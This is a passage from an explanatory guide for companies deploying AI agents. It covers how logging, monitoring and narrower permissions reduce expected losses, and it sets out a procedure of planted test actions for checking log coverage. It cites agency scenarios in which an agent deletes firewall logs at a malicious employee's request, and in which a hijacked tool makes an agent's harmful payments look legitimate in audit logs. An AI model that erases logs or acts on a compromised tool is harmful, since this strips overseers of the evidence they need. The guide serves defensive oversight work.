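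Finally, the formula counts a record only if it helps someone stop the harm. After the harm, a log can also help a company reverse ledger entries, persuade a bank to return money, or find other invoices that the agent changed in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's account of oversight includes investigating incidents after they occur, as well as auditing and monitoring.

Suppose the log lets the company recover 20% of the loss from a recorded harm that nobody stops. The break-even point then falls from $3.5 million to about $2.6 million, and B becomes better than both A and using no agent between $2.6 million and $4 million. A modest recovery can therefore justify the better log, and a buyer who considers only live alerts will undervalue it.

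### Logs or narrower permissions?

Moving from A to B raises coverage from 30% to 95% but cuts the expected loss by only about a quarter. Even a perfect log would leave 65% of the expected loss, because the monitor misses some harms and people respond too slowly to others. Limiting what the agent can do works without a monitor or a quick response.

Suppose L is $5 million on surface A, mostly because the agent can change suppliers' bank details. If the company removes that permission, L falls to $1 million, and the agent's value falls by $4,000 a month because a clerk now makes those changes. A is then worth about $17,000 a month after expected losses, instead of losing nearly $15,000. With the same restriction, B is worth about $11,300 a month. Removing the permission helps far more than the better log would have, and it makes the log less important to the choice.

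The six agencies go further and recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so an ordinary company may find this recommendation too strict. Their advice never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access applies more widely, as does their suggestion to consider whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all. For example, a script can match invoice numbers to purchase orders, and a company could drop some checks entirely.

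Some institutions already limit access instead of relying on records. Wagner explains in *Agentic AI security* that faculty at the University of Pennsylvania's law school can't connect Claude, ChatGPT or other outside agents to the school's email, calendars or files. The faculty lose some useful features, but the school doesn't have to find out afterwards what an outside agent did in somebody's inbox.

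Permissions have gaps too. Cowork follows an organisation's limits on network access, but Anthropic says that those limits don't cover web search, web fetch (which reads pages from the internet) or MCP connections. An administrator who has blocked every outside site in the network settings might wrongly believe that the agent can't reach the web. A log of tool calls could reveal the mistake.

Isolation can also protect logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. This takes little effort and makes later investigations more reliable.

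A company with a limited budget should usually start by removing permissions that the task doesn't need. It can then spend on recording and monitoring how the agent uses the permissions that remain, such as the invoice agent's permission to change the ledger.

### Do logs give false assurance?

A sceptic could object that a detailed log makes managers feel safe without making the company much safer. They may stop checking the agent's work, or give it access they would otherwise have refused.

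B's log reduces the expected loss by about a quarter, so a rise in p of only about a third would cancel the benefit. If managers trust the log and relax approvals until harmful actions happen in 1.34% of months instead of 1%, B is no safer than A.

A log can also mislead the people who do read it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The agent's trusted identity appears on each action, so the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". The agencies add that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes the few important entries harder to find.

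The objection is right about how people may behave, but removing the log wouldn't solve the problem. A company with no log receives no alerts, and managers can mistake that for safety just as easily. They would also have less evidence when something went wrong. It is better to keep the log and stop treating its existence as a reason to trust the agent. Managers should relax an approval rule only after tests show that staff notice and stop the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Each log should also have a named person who reads it and a short written list of what it misses.

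### A procedure for buyers

The same product may suit one task and not another, so an organisation should check its legal duties and then decide what records it needs for each task. That decision should depend on how much harm the worst plausible mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, for example, tells users to approve each step manually when an action would be hard to undo, such as a purchase, and to start scheduled tasks with low-risk work like summaries. Seattle University instead classes Cowork as a whole as high-risk and sends users to its IT department, which is simpler to run but doesn't distinguish between a summary and a purchase.

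For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Task | Worst plausible mistake | Minimum record | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| List mismatched invoices | An hour of wasted work | The time and the user | Read only |
| Correct the ledger | Wrong accounts, which a clerk can fix | The instruction and the old and new amounts, until after the annual audit | Edit, but not delete |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A large payment that nobody can recover | The same, plus an alert before any payment | Draft only, for a person to approve |

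A product that fails the third row could still handle the first two. The veto then applies only where the stakes justify it, and elsewhere the company can weigh records against price and usefulness.

**Plant test actions.** Before employees get access, the company should turn on the records and run harmless actions that it can recognise later, such as a change to an invoice numbered TEST-7731. It should repeat them on each route employees could use, including the desktop app, the web, the terminal and scheduled tasks. A useful set would include:

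- a change to one amount in a copy of the ledger
- a script that alters five lines and prints only "done"
- an attempt to open a folder the agent isn't allowed to read
- a correction that the agent hands to a second agent
- the same job under a company login and then under an API key

Some of these, such as a Claude Code job under an API key, will probably leave gaps. The test shows whether the gaps are where the company expects them.

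Anthropic customers can arrange a separate Enterprise test organisation through their sales representative. Testing there keeps mistakes out of the real ledger, but the settings may differ from the ones employees use, so a few tests should also run in the live organisation, using dummy files.

**Someone other than the person who planted the actions should check that they appear in the log.** The checker should try to establish from the records alone who asked for each change, what the agent did and who approved it. Because transcripts from Anthropic don't appear immediately, the checker could look after an hour and again the next day.

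As with a lab's own coverage figures, the company should count the results separately for each route.

A second round can test the response. The company plants 40 actions that its monitor ought to flag, without telling the staff who handle alerts, and counts how many of the actions those staff stop in time. This measures c × d × t directly. If they stop 6 of the 40, the rate is 15%, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. A company that had assumed surface B's 33% would learn that it had been too optimistic. Staff may find planted actions easier to spot than real misconduct, so the true rate could be lower still.

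**An organisation should repeat its tests after product updates.** An update can remove information from a log, as when Anthropic took file names out of the Activity Feed in September. It can also open a new route that nobody has tested. On 10 September, according to Harmonic Security, Anthropic turned on its Chrome extension and Cowork's built-in browser by default for Enterprise customers that hadn't already disabled them. Employees got no notice about the built-in browser. A role with "All capabilities" also gets every capability that Anthropic adds later.

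Vendors' documentation can also be out of date. Anthropic's documentation listed Dispatch, which lets people assign Cowork tasks from a phone, as available only on its Pro and Max plans. Harmonic Security checked on 10 September and found it in the desktop app on a Team plan. A company that relied on the documentation would have left Dispatch out of its tests.

The company could run perhaps ten of its test actions every week, and the full set after any change to the model, the app, the plan or the administrator's settings. It should note the date and software version each time so that it can tell when a record disappeared. If a test fails on one route, the company can move its high-stakes tasks off that route until the record returns, and let employees keep using the product for everything else.
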